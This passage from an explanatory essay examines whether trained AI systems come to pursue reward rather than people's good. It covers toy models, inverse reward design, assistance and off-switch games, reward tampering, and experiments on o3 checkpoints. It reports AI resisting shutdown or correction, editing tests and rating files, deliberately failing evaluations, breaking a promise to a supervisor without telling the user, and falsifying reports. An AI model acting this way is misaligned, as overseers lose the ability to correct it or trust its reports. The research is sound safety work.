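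Some of the dispute may be about wording. Turner recounts challenging Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which Bengio presented reward maximisation as the result of such training. A reader of the essay suggested that the two were discussing different things, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the trained policy pursues. Turner disagreed because he remembered Bengio saying that trained policies would by default keep maximising reward in situations unlike their training. Another reader, Olli Järviniemi, agrees with Turner that agents don't by definition pursue reward, but thinks some forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

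### A toy model of the competition

Turner's point about broad curricula is easier to judge with numbers. A toy model that a safety researcher published in 2026 supplies some. On each attempt at a task, the system either reasons about what will earn reward, with probability p, or it doesn't. Its expected reward is s_R when it does and s_L when it doesn't. The L stands for *local skill*, meaning habits that suit the task without any thought of reward. Overall, the system can expect

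$$J=p\,s_R+(1-p)\,s_L$$

Training can raise J by making reward-seeking more common or by improving local skill. To compare the two, the model writes p = σ(x) and s_L = σ(y), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) is the *sigmoid* function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), so the pushes on the two underlying parameters are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=p(1-p)(s_R-s_L),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial y}=(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)$$

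How strongly training favours reward-seeking depends on the *skill gap*, s_R − s_L, which is how much more reward the system earns by thinking about reward. It also depends on p because, as Turner points out, training can't reinforce reasoning that never occurs.

Suppose the system reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts, and doing so raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.9. The push on x is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297. The push on y is 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.2376, which is 80 times as large. Local skill therefore improves quickly and closes the gap. If we hold s_R at 0.9 and solve the equations up to the point where s_L is also 0.9, p rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent.

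Now suppose the system trains in N such environments. Assume that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between them, because working out what a grader rewards is much the same everywhere, and that local skill doesn't transfer at all. Each round of training then pushes x a total of N times but pushes each environment's y only once. With 80 environments the two pushes start out equal, and with 1,000 the push towards reward-seeking is more than 12 times as large.

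The equations also show how the race ends:

| Environments | Share of reward-seeking attempts when local skill catches up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 80 | about 13% |
| 100 | more than 99.9999% |

The change is abrupt because the more often reward-seeking occurs, the more often training can reinforce it. If reward-seeking starts at 1 per cent of attempts, then with about 87 environments or more, its share passes one half before local skill catches up. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the threshold is about 850 environments. Local skill still catches up eventually, but very slowly once almost no attempts rely on it.

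These figures depend on some unrealistic assumptions:

- Every attempt either involves reward-seeking or doesn't, with nothing in between.
- A single number fixes how prone the system is to it.
- The two skills never help each other. In reality a system that reasons about its grader still has to do the task, so better local skill would probably raise s_R too. The gap would then last longer, which favours reward-seeking.
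- Lessons from different environments simply add up.

The table also treats all the environments as identical. The model's author ran simulations with varied environments, where transfer depended on how similar they were. Reward-seeking still grew with diversity, as long as it increased reward on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The author warns against taking the details seriously, and proposes training small language models to measure the gap and the transfer directly.

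The assumption that matters most for altruism is that only reward-seeking transfers between environments, but other skills, such as arithmetic, transfer too. Concern for the person being helped might also transfer, since a system can ask what would do someone good whether that person is a widow, a student or a man with a restaurant plan. If skill at answering that question transfers as well as reward-seeking does, diversity multiplies both pushes by N, and skilled concern keeps its 80-to-1 advantage in a thousand environments. Diversity favours reward-seeking only over habits that are too narrow to transfer.

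### When caring already earns full reward

Suppose a caring policy gets the maximum score from the grader, so that s_L = s_R = 1. The gap is then zero, so there is no push towards reward-seeking, no matter how common reward-seeking is or how many environments there are. In this model, that is the best case for a developer who wants an altruistic AI.

But a zero gap doesn't remove reward-seeking either. If the system reasons about reward in 1 per cent of attempts at the start, training leaves the figure at 1 per cent, because those attempts score as well as the others. Training would reduce the figure only if reward-seeking attempts scored lower. A small penalty for long reasoning could have that effect if thinking about the grader takes extra words. With a penalty of 0.02, the push on x is −0.000198, which is weak and shrinks further as reward-seeking becomes rarer.

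If the grader makes mistakes, the gap in reward persists. The charity's welfare-tracking helper earns 0.99 per request on average, while a helper that tracks ratings earns 1. The caring helper can't make up the missing 0.01 by becoming more skilful, because it loses those points by being good to people. With a fixed gap, the time reward-seeking takes to reach a given share is inversely proportional to the gap. A gap of 0.01 takes 30 times as long as a gap of 0.3, but reward-seeking still reaches that share if training continues. Habits of flattery could close the gap first, and the system would then fail the same people without seeking reward. Cotra's argument is strongest where the grader's errors are too varied for a few habits to exploit.

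A developer also has to account for what a reward-seeker could gain by tampering. If the helper can edit the file of ratings, it may be able to score higher by doing so than by any honest means. Only some attempts in training have to find the file for this gap in scores to appear.

Cohen's problem remains even when there is no gap between reward and welfare during training. Until the agent holds up its sheet of paper, the box and the camera agree, so aiming at either earns the same reward and training doesn't push the agent towards the camera. Cohen claims that an advanced agent will investigate the difference and then act on what it finds. Closing the gap removes the pressure that Cotra describes, but it doesn't settle what an agent will do when it first meets a case where reward and welfare diverge.

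### Stopping the updates early

A small gap takes effect slowly, so a developer might stop training before it has done much damage. Byrnes has considered this option for agents that learn like a brain and keep adjusting their desires as they act. He compares the process to sculpture, with each update carving the agent's desires into a closer match to its reward function. If the carving goes on too long, which he calls *over-sculpting*, the desires also come to fit the reward function's mistakes, and the agent exploits them. Turner's advice about the litter robot limits the carving by keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

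Stopping training early leaves the agent *under-sculpted*, with desires that are only rough approximations and may depend on accidents such as which cases came first. The video-game agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin had such a desire, and more updates with the coin in different places could have corrected it. Further updates teach an agent the purpose of a good reward as well as how to exploit a bad one.

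Byrnes sees another problem with stopping the updates if the agent keeps learning about the world. It will form new ideas and need some attitude to them. Suppose the charity freezes its helper's values after a month of questions about money and housing. A year later the helper understands dementia, and a daughter asks whether to keep telling her father that his wife is dead when he asks where she is. Someone has to decide whether kindness here means telling him the truth. With its values frozen, the helper has to extend what it learned from questions about money and housing. If its values can still change, the daughter's rating will help to shape them, and she may give a higher rating to whichever answer makes her feel less guilty.

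## Does it help if the AI must infer what people want?

The charity never rated an answer about dementia, so its ratings are a poor guide to what the helper should say to the daughter. If the helper treats its reward function as the definition of kindness, it will apply that function anyway. Some researchers want AI systems to treat a reward function as fallible evidence of what people want. They hope such a system would ask before acting, accept correction, and value a high score only as information.

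### Treating the stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours quick routes and keeping off the grass. If the robot meets lava and maximises this function, it drives straight in, because Alice never thought about lava and so didn't penalise it.

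The alternative is a robot that asks why Alice wrote this function. It assumes that she had a particular training world in mind, M̃, and chose a function that works well there. Each route has features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. If w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote and w* is the set she really means, the robot assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

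Here φ̃ lists the average features of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in the training world, and β sets how skilled the robot takes Alice to be. She is more likely to write a function the better its results in training are by her real standards. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief about what she means:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

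P(w) is the robot's belief before it saw Alice's function, and Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential over every function she could have written. No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava doesn't change the top or the bottom of the fraction. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's function and remains as uncertain about it as before.

This uncertainty isn't enough to keep it out of the lava. Suppose an ordinary step costs 1, and the robot thinks a step on lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The direct route has three ordinary steps and one on lava, so its expected value is −3. A detour of six ordinary steps is worth −6. A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw several sets of weights w_i from its belief and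 judge each step by the worst of them:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\ \min_{w\in\{w_i\}} w^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

The direct route is now worth −13, and the robot takes the detour.

The researchers tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when one of its features identified it. It also tended to avoid lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both the cautious robot and one that took Alice literally did worse when a classifier had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to label lava as one of the three.

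A robot this cautious would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, a cautious helper might refuse to discuss dementia at all, which wouldn't help the daughter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the AI should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. Their method helps less with the man who wants to invest in a restaurant, because it assumes that whatever scored well in training was roughly what the designer wanted, and in his case the mistake was in the training itself.

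### Sharing a payoff that only the person knows

Asking questions makes more sense if the AI and the person are working together. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes such a partnership, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning can infer that she wants coffee. In an assistance game, the robot's goal is for her to have what she wants, so it would help her get coffee rather than seek coffee for itself.

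Formally, the person and the AI receive the same payoff at each step, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, the person's action a_H and the AI's action a_R. The parameter θ describes the person's preferences, which she knows, but the AI starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The AI has no payoff of its own to weigh against hers, so no altruism weight λ is necessary.

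The shared payoff gives the person a reason to teach the AI what she wants. In one example, she makes two office supplies, and the AI then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But an AI that saw two paperclips might conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, and the AI takes this to mean that she has little preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on those the AI makes. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found similar teaching when they solved larger games.

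### Letting a person switch it off

The same payoff can give the AI a reason to accept being switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues let an AI choose between acting at once, switching itself off, and proposing the act and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. She knows which, but the AI doesn't. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI defers to her and she never makes mistakes, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

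Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 10=6-10e$$

At e = 0.2, deferring is worth 4, still twice the value of acting. At e = 0.4 the two are equal, and above that the AI does better by ignoring her. More generally, if the AI thinks the act is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). Deferring is better only when e is less than 1 − p, that is, when the person is less likely to be wrong than the AI.

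In the paper, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the principle is similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the act could turn out well or badly. An AI that is certain of its judgement has reason to defer only if the person never errs. For example, they say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

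An AI that defers for this reason seeks permission because permission is evidence that the act will do the person good, not because it values approval. If it learned that she had pressed the switch by accident, it would have no reason to care about the press itself, whereas an approval-seeker might still try to win her over.

### When the uncertainty runs out

The AI's reason to defer weakens as it becomes more confident. If its confidence rises from 0.6 to 0.99, it has reason to defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. It gains that confidence by learning from people, so the more it learns, the less reason it has to defer to them. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed a related danger, that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

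The dispute is mainly between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and the Berkeley centre led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games. A blog post, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), illustrates the objection with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. Because the AI isn't sure which colour that is, it has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

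Defenders reply that if an AI has correctly learned what people want, people no longer need to correct it. They add that the AI may never become certain, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases where the AI remains uncertain about a person's goal even if she acts perfectly. Suppose one action is the only best choice under her real goal, and one of two equally good choices under another goal. If the AI initially treats the two goals as equally likely, and she picks at random among her best actions, seeing that action raises its confidence in her real goal only to two-thirds. She could help by choosing actions that distinguish the goals, provided that the AI interprets them as deliberate signals.

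An AI's lasting doubt about what people want protects them only if it covers the right possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which it doesn't. An AI chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error has made the AI believe the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ. The faulty AI expects either 2 or 54, so it takes the risk whatever the human advises. When θ is 1, which happens with a faulty AI in 5 per cent of games, the human loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all games, and the human can never gain more than 2 in a game, so the average result is negative.

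Letting the human order a shutdown partway through doesn't help. The faulty AI calculates that continuing is good whether θ is 0 or 1, so it can only interpret the order as one of the human's occasional random mistakes. If programmers hard-code the AI to obey, the human can recommend the safe act and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one, which earns an average of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the place where the shutdown button works if it can. Offering a large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI shut itself down.

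One proposed safeguard has the AI follow orders for a trial period, then keep deferring if its model predicted those orders badly. Carey replies that an AI that confuses two actions could predict the orders perfectly and still always carry out the wrong one. He would rather have a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove it. The AI he warns about sincerely pursues what it takes to be the human's good, rather than reward itself, but it is just as hard to stop as a reward maximiser.

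### Choosing whom to ask

An AI that infers what people want still maximises an expected quantity, even if its model of people is correct. It learns from people what that quantity is, and if it can influence what they teach it, it may prefer to learn a goal that is easy to satisfy.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who takes career advice from whichever parent it asks. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts a reward function that will earn it 10. If the answer is "doctor", it adopts one that will earn it 1. When the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it asks its mother. It would do so even if asking her reduced its reward by 1 under both functions, because it would still earn 9 instead of 1. Asking her would then leave the child worse off whichever reward function was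 the right one.

The researchers define two properties that a good learning process should have. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle which reward function is right and the agent can only discover those facts. Formally, some fixed rule P(R | μ) must link each possible world μ to reward functions R, so that after any history h,

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

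A process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. That is, from any point onwards,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]$$

must be the same for every policy π. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones are still open to influence:

| What the child believes | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| Its parents agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable, because either parent reveals the same fact |
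| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable, because the choice of parent doesn't change the odds but can change the answer |
| Its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor" | Riggable, because the child can choose the answer |

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

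An agent may also avoid asking what people want. Armstrong and colleagues put the career problem on a small grid, with money above the agent and a stethoscope below. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". But its reward function remained an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers until it asked, so it took the money without asking. This earned 4.9 under the mixture and −0.1 under the correct reward function. A helper built this way might avoid asking a client what she wants because it expects an inconvenient answer.

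The researchers' remedy is to have the AI aim at what people would have said if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Suppose an AI must obey whatever instructions are in an envelope in an hour. It can write them itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it had to obey the instructions that would have been there had nobody switched it on. But the researchers warn that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking people, although they want an AI that learns from people partly because they expect to have missed something.

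An assistance game is uninfluenceable in theory, because θ is a fixed fact that the AI can discover but not change. In practice, the AI also needs a correct model of how people's behaviour reveals θ. If the daughter says yes only because the helper has worn her down, and the helper's model treats every yes as sincere, it will count her answer as good evidence of what she wants.

### Judging a plan by the present reward function

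Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can alter their own reward function. Suppose the charity's helper could rewrite the program that scores its replies so that every reply earned a 1. If it judges this plan by the program it will have afterwards, the plan looks perfect. If it judges the plan by its present program, the rewrite gains nothing, because the replies are no better. Formally, at time k the agent replaces the sum on the left with the one on the right:

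$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

S_t is the situation at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function at that time. The agent now uses its current reward function to value future situations, so it has no reason to make that function easier to satisfy.

But it may have a reason to protect its present standard from correction. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid where the user wants diamonds but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the settings itself. They work out what the best policy would be under several designs:

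| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the rewards it will receive | Changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both count, and gathers both |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how later changes would affect its own actions | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user and gathers diamonds |
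| By what it infers the user wants | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |

The agent avoids the user because it really cares about rocks. An AI that sincerely held a mistaken idea of kindness could likewise resist correction, even if it had no interest in reward.

The designs that behave well depend on several assumptions, including that changing the reward function has no other benefits, such as persuading others that the AI will cooperate. The agent that infers what the user wants also has an incentive to gather information, so it might interrogate people forcefully.

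None of this stops the agent from feeding the reward function false input. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera, much as Cohen's agent holds up a sheet of paper. Everitt and colleagues recommend basing reward on what the agent believes about the diamonds. An agent that stuck the pictures there knows they aren't diamonds, so it gets no reward for them. As with Byrnes's sympathy reward, the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. These remedies also assume that the designers gave the agent a good objective and that the agent pursues it. The researchers set aside the possibility that a trained network has learned some other aim, which is the main worry about language models.

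### Wanting what is good

An AI that knew exactly what people wanted and pursued it could still do harm, because people sometimes want things that are bad for themselves or others. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome Russell's proposal that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those are. But they think a machine should also judge which ends are worth pursuing by responding to *normative reasons*, considerations that count in favour of an end whether or not anyone wants it. They argue that uncertainty is ad hoc in Russell's account, and that a machine reflecting on good reasons would have a principled basis for being uncertain about people's ends.

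Wright (2023) makes a more directly Kantian criticism in *Humanity Compatible*. Suppose a woman declines medical treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. Wright worries that an AI that satisfies preferences would decide that she "really" wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. A Kantian AI would respect her refusal first and then try to help her overcome her fear. Wright doesn't think a machine could itself be virtuous in Kant's sense, since it can't freely choose to do what is right because it is right.

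These critics rightly point out that an assistance game leaves out the aim of altruism, which is a person's good. What she wants is only a guide to that. But a machine can misjudge reasons as easily as preferences, and if its developers teach it about reasons by grading its answers, they again rely on a proxy reward. A machine that trusts its own judgement of the woman's good may also be harder for her to correct. Wright tries to prevent this by putting respect for her choice first.

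### Language models that ask

Researchers have started applying these ideas to larger problems and to language models. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier assistance games involved tasks such as collecting lemons and had about ten possible preferences or fewer, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to an assistant that can both talk to its user and act. The assistant considers possible intentions in ordinary language and weighs what it could learn by asking. In the experiments, another language model plays the user. A real user may answer differently, which would leave the assistant with the kind of faulty model Carey warns about.

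Existing models ask questions when they are unsure, but not reliably. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed a partner's instructions to place pieces, some of which were easy to confuse. The researchers measured three models' beliefs from images, and all three models asked more often when their beliefs were spread over more possibilities. Almost every question named the confusing piece, but the models' uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably. A model might also ask questions only because its graders like them.

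Evidence about off switches is less encouraging. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats the off-switch problem as an assistance game, cites observations of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro violating requirements for a safe AI. Those models were trained on rewards in the ordinary way, so their behaviour is a reason to look for a better design but doesn't test the assistance game itself.

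## Do language models pursue the grader's approval?

Companies mostly train language models on ordinary rewards, so we can check whether those models have come to pursue the reward itself. Some of them do reason about it. In one test by Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but some stray-looking data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model concluded that it should give an even number and answered 4.

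That version was a checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make the model better at hard problems and had not yet given it any safety training. o3 writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers, so the researchers could read its reasoning. They chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that such reasoning happens but not how often.

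### What models write about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) measured how this reasoning changed over the course of o3's training. They call it *metagaming*. A model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario its task describes, such as whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code.

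In early tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, it remarked in 2 per cent of samples that it might be in such a test. By the end of the capabilities training the figure had risen to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming in the broader sense also became more common on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test about falsifying logs the model metagamed more and more while its reasoning stayed about the same length.

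In one version of a test, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would stop its developers from deploying it, and in a second version, that a low score would. As training went on, the model talked more about being evaluated, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to fail on purpose.

Metagaming isn't in itself misconduct, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. In a test where the model could hide power-seeking answers from a safety board, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked for the wider misconduct that training on reward hacks has produced in other models, and found none.

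Alignment training had mixed effects. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples between the late checkpoint and the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down bad ones. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. In the quiz test, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and deliberate failure rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

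Models rarely write such things in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

But a model can take its grader into account without writing anything about it. Højmark and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic, which monitored the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

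Written reasoning can also be too convoluted to reveal a motive. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about the same o3 checkpoints, describes chains of thought about what "they" would want the model to think "they" want. Such reasoning fits almost any interpretation, including that the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

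Højmark and colleagues therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Similarly, the old man's two neighbours could be told apart by how they responded when his will changed.

A researcher could tell the model what the grader wants, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. One model in these experiments reasoned that it should follow the users' preference over the grader's because graders would reward that. Someone who saw only its answer would have thought it was loyal to users.

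The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it to predict thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, written as though some claim were true. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied that behaviour.

Teaching a model one preference at a time didn't show whose approval it was pursuing. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented EU law that required a certain style of code. The model inferred that the leadership must want everyone to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and do it for the users' sake.

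So the researchers set the grader against someone else. They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims:

| | Grader prefers | Users prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | Double quotation marks | Single quotation marks |
| Second copy | Single quotation marks | Double quotation marks |

The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses double quotation marks than the second:

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}(\text{first copy})-\text{rate}(\text{second copy})$$

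Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent. The gap is 60 percentage points, which means the model tends to side with the grader. If the model has a fixed habit of using double quotation marks 90 per cent of the time, both copies do so and the gap is zero. If it sides with users, the gap is negative.

They repeated this with two other programming choices: how to build a list, and whether a program should handle errors or stop. Neither option is right in itself, so a model has little other reason to switch. They also replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or with the invented EU law, which they expected models to care about least. For most comparisons they converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent cannot move much further in that direction.

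### Checking the method on known cases

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model is pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. They told gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to act for the grader, the users or the leadership, and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own aim, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the results.

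On short programming problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. Across four kinds of coding task, it failed only with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of them. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four tasks, but not always far enough to reverse that preference. The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in which party a model favours than at identifying that party. The researchers also warn that this brief training probably gave the models only superficial preferences, so passing this check doesn't prove that the method can find a deep one.

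A harder check used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained separately. Redwood had rewarded them for code that passed automatic tests, and they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The documents about coding style didn't mention cheating. If the models had learned only a narrow trick, their training should not have made them more responsive to which quotation marks a grader preferred.

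The models that had learned to cheat did pursue the grader's approval more than the originals. On one style choice, how to build a list, the average grader gap on short programming problems was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5. On most of the other tasks, the cheating models also favoured the grader's preference more than the originals did, though Kimi K2.5 was an exception on one of them.

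### The grader's influence during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. They made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties and every style choice in both directions, and tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task.

On average, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than the earlier ones, whichever party it was compared with. The estimated probability that the average gap had grown was 1.000, to three decimal places, for all three pairings. The result was less consistent on individual tasks. When the task included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users had probably shrunk.

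The gap could also have grown because users and the leadership lost influence while the grader's stayed the same. The invented EU law helps rule this out. If users and the leadership had lost influence, models should have become less inclined to favour them over the law, but they probably became slightly more inclined to.

Another possibility is that later checkpoints were just better at using what they had read, since they mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only the samples in which the model correctly recalled who preferred what, and the average gap still grew. But for ten of the tasks, this left at most 1.1 per cent of the early checkpoint's samples per task. A model that had become a better programmer might also respond more to graders simply because it associates them with code. The researchers haven't tested this by setting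 the grader against an authority closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

The toy model predicts this kind of increase when reward-seeking transfers between tasks better than other skills do. But this increase comes from one training run of one model, so other runs could turn out differently.

### A promise that depended on the grader

Using the wrong quotation marks hurts nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty, in a test they call Broken Promises. An AI agent has a programming task that it can finish only with a certain editing tool. To get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It must then either break its promise or fail the task.

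One copy of each checkpoint read documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy read documents in which the two had swapped preferences. In about 300 runs each, the copies broke their promise this often:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

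Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87 per cent doesn't mean that they made it dishonest. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, and the copy with that belief kept its word 91 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only that copy might have concluded that OpenAI had trained it to be trustworthy. In that copy's documents, the leadership, not the grader, wanted the task finished whatever it took. The late checkpoint had mostly followed the grader, whether that meant breaking its promise or keeping it.

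In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that a grader would run the tests and mark it down if they failed. It made the promise, then broke it anyway by using the tool, and didn't tell the user. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

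These checkpoints had not yet had safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In the comments on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a reader notes that the released o3 scored lower in the post's test than two of the checkpoints. But the same reader also quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya's observation that models reasoned more about reward again when they received more capabilities training after safety training, though the researchers hadn't studied this closely.

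The method also doesn't show whether the late checkpoint pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. More capable models may notice that someone has tampered with their beliefs and hide how they would otherwise have acted. A small gap would then be hard to interpret, especially as the researchers had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

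### Tasks that look graded

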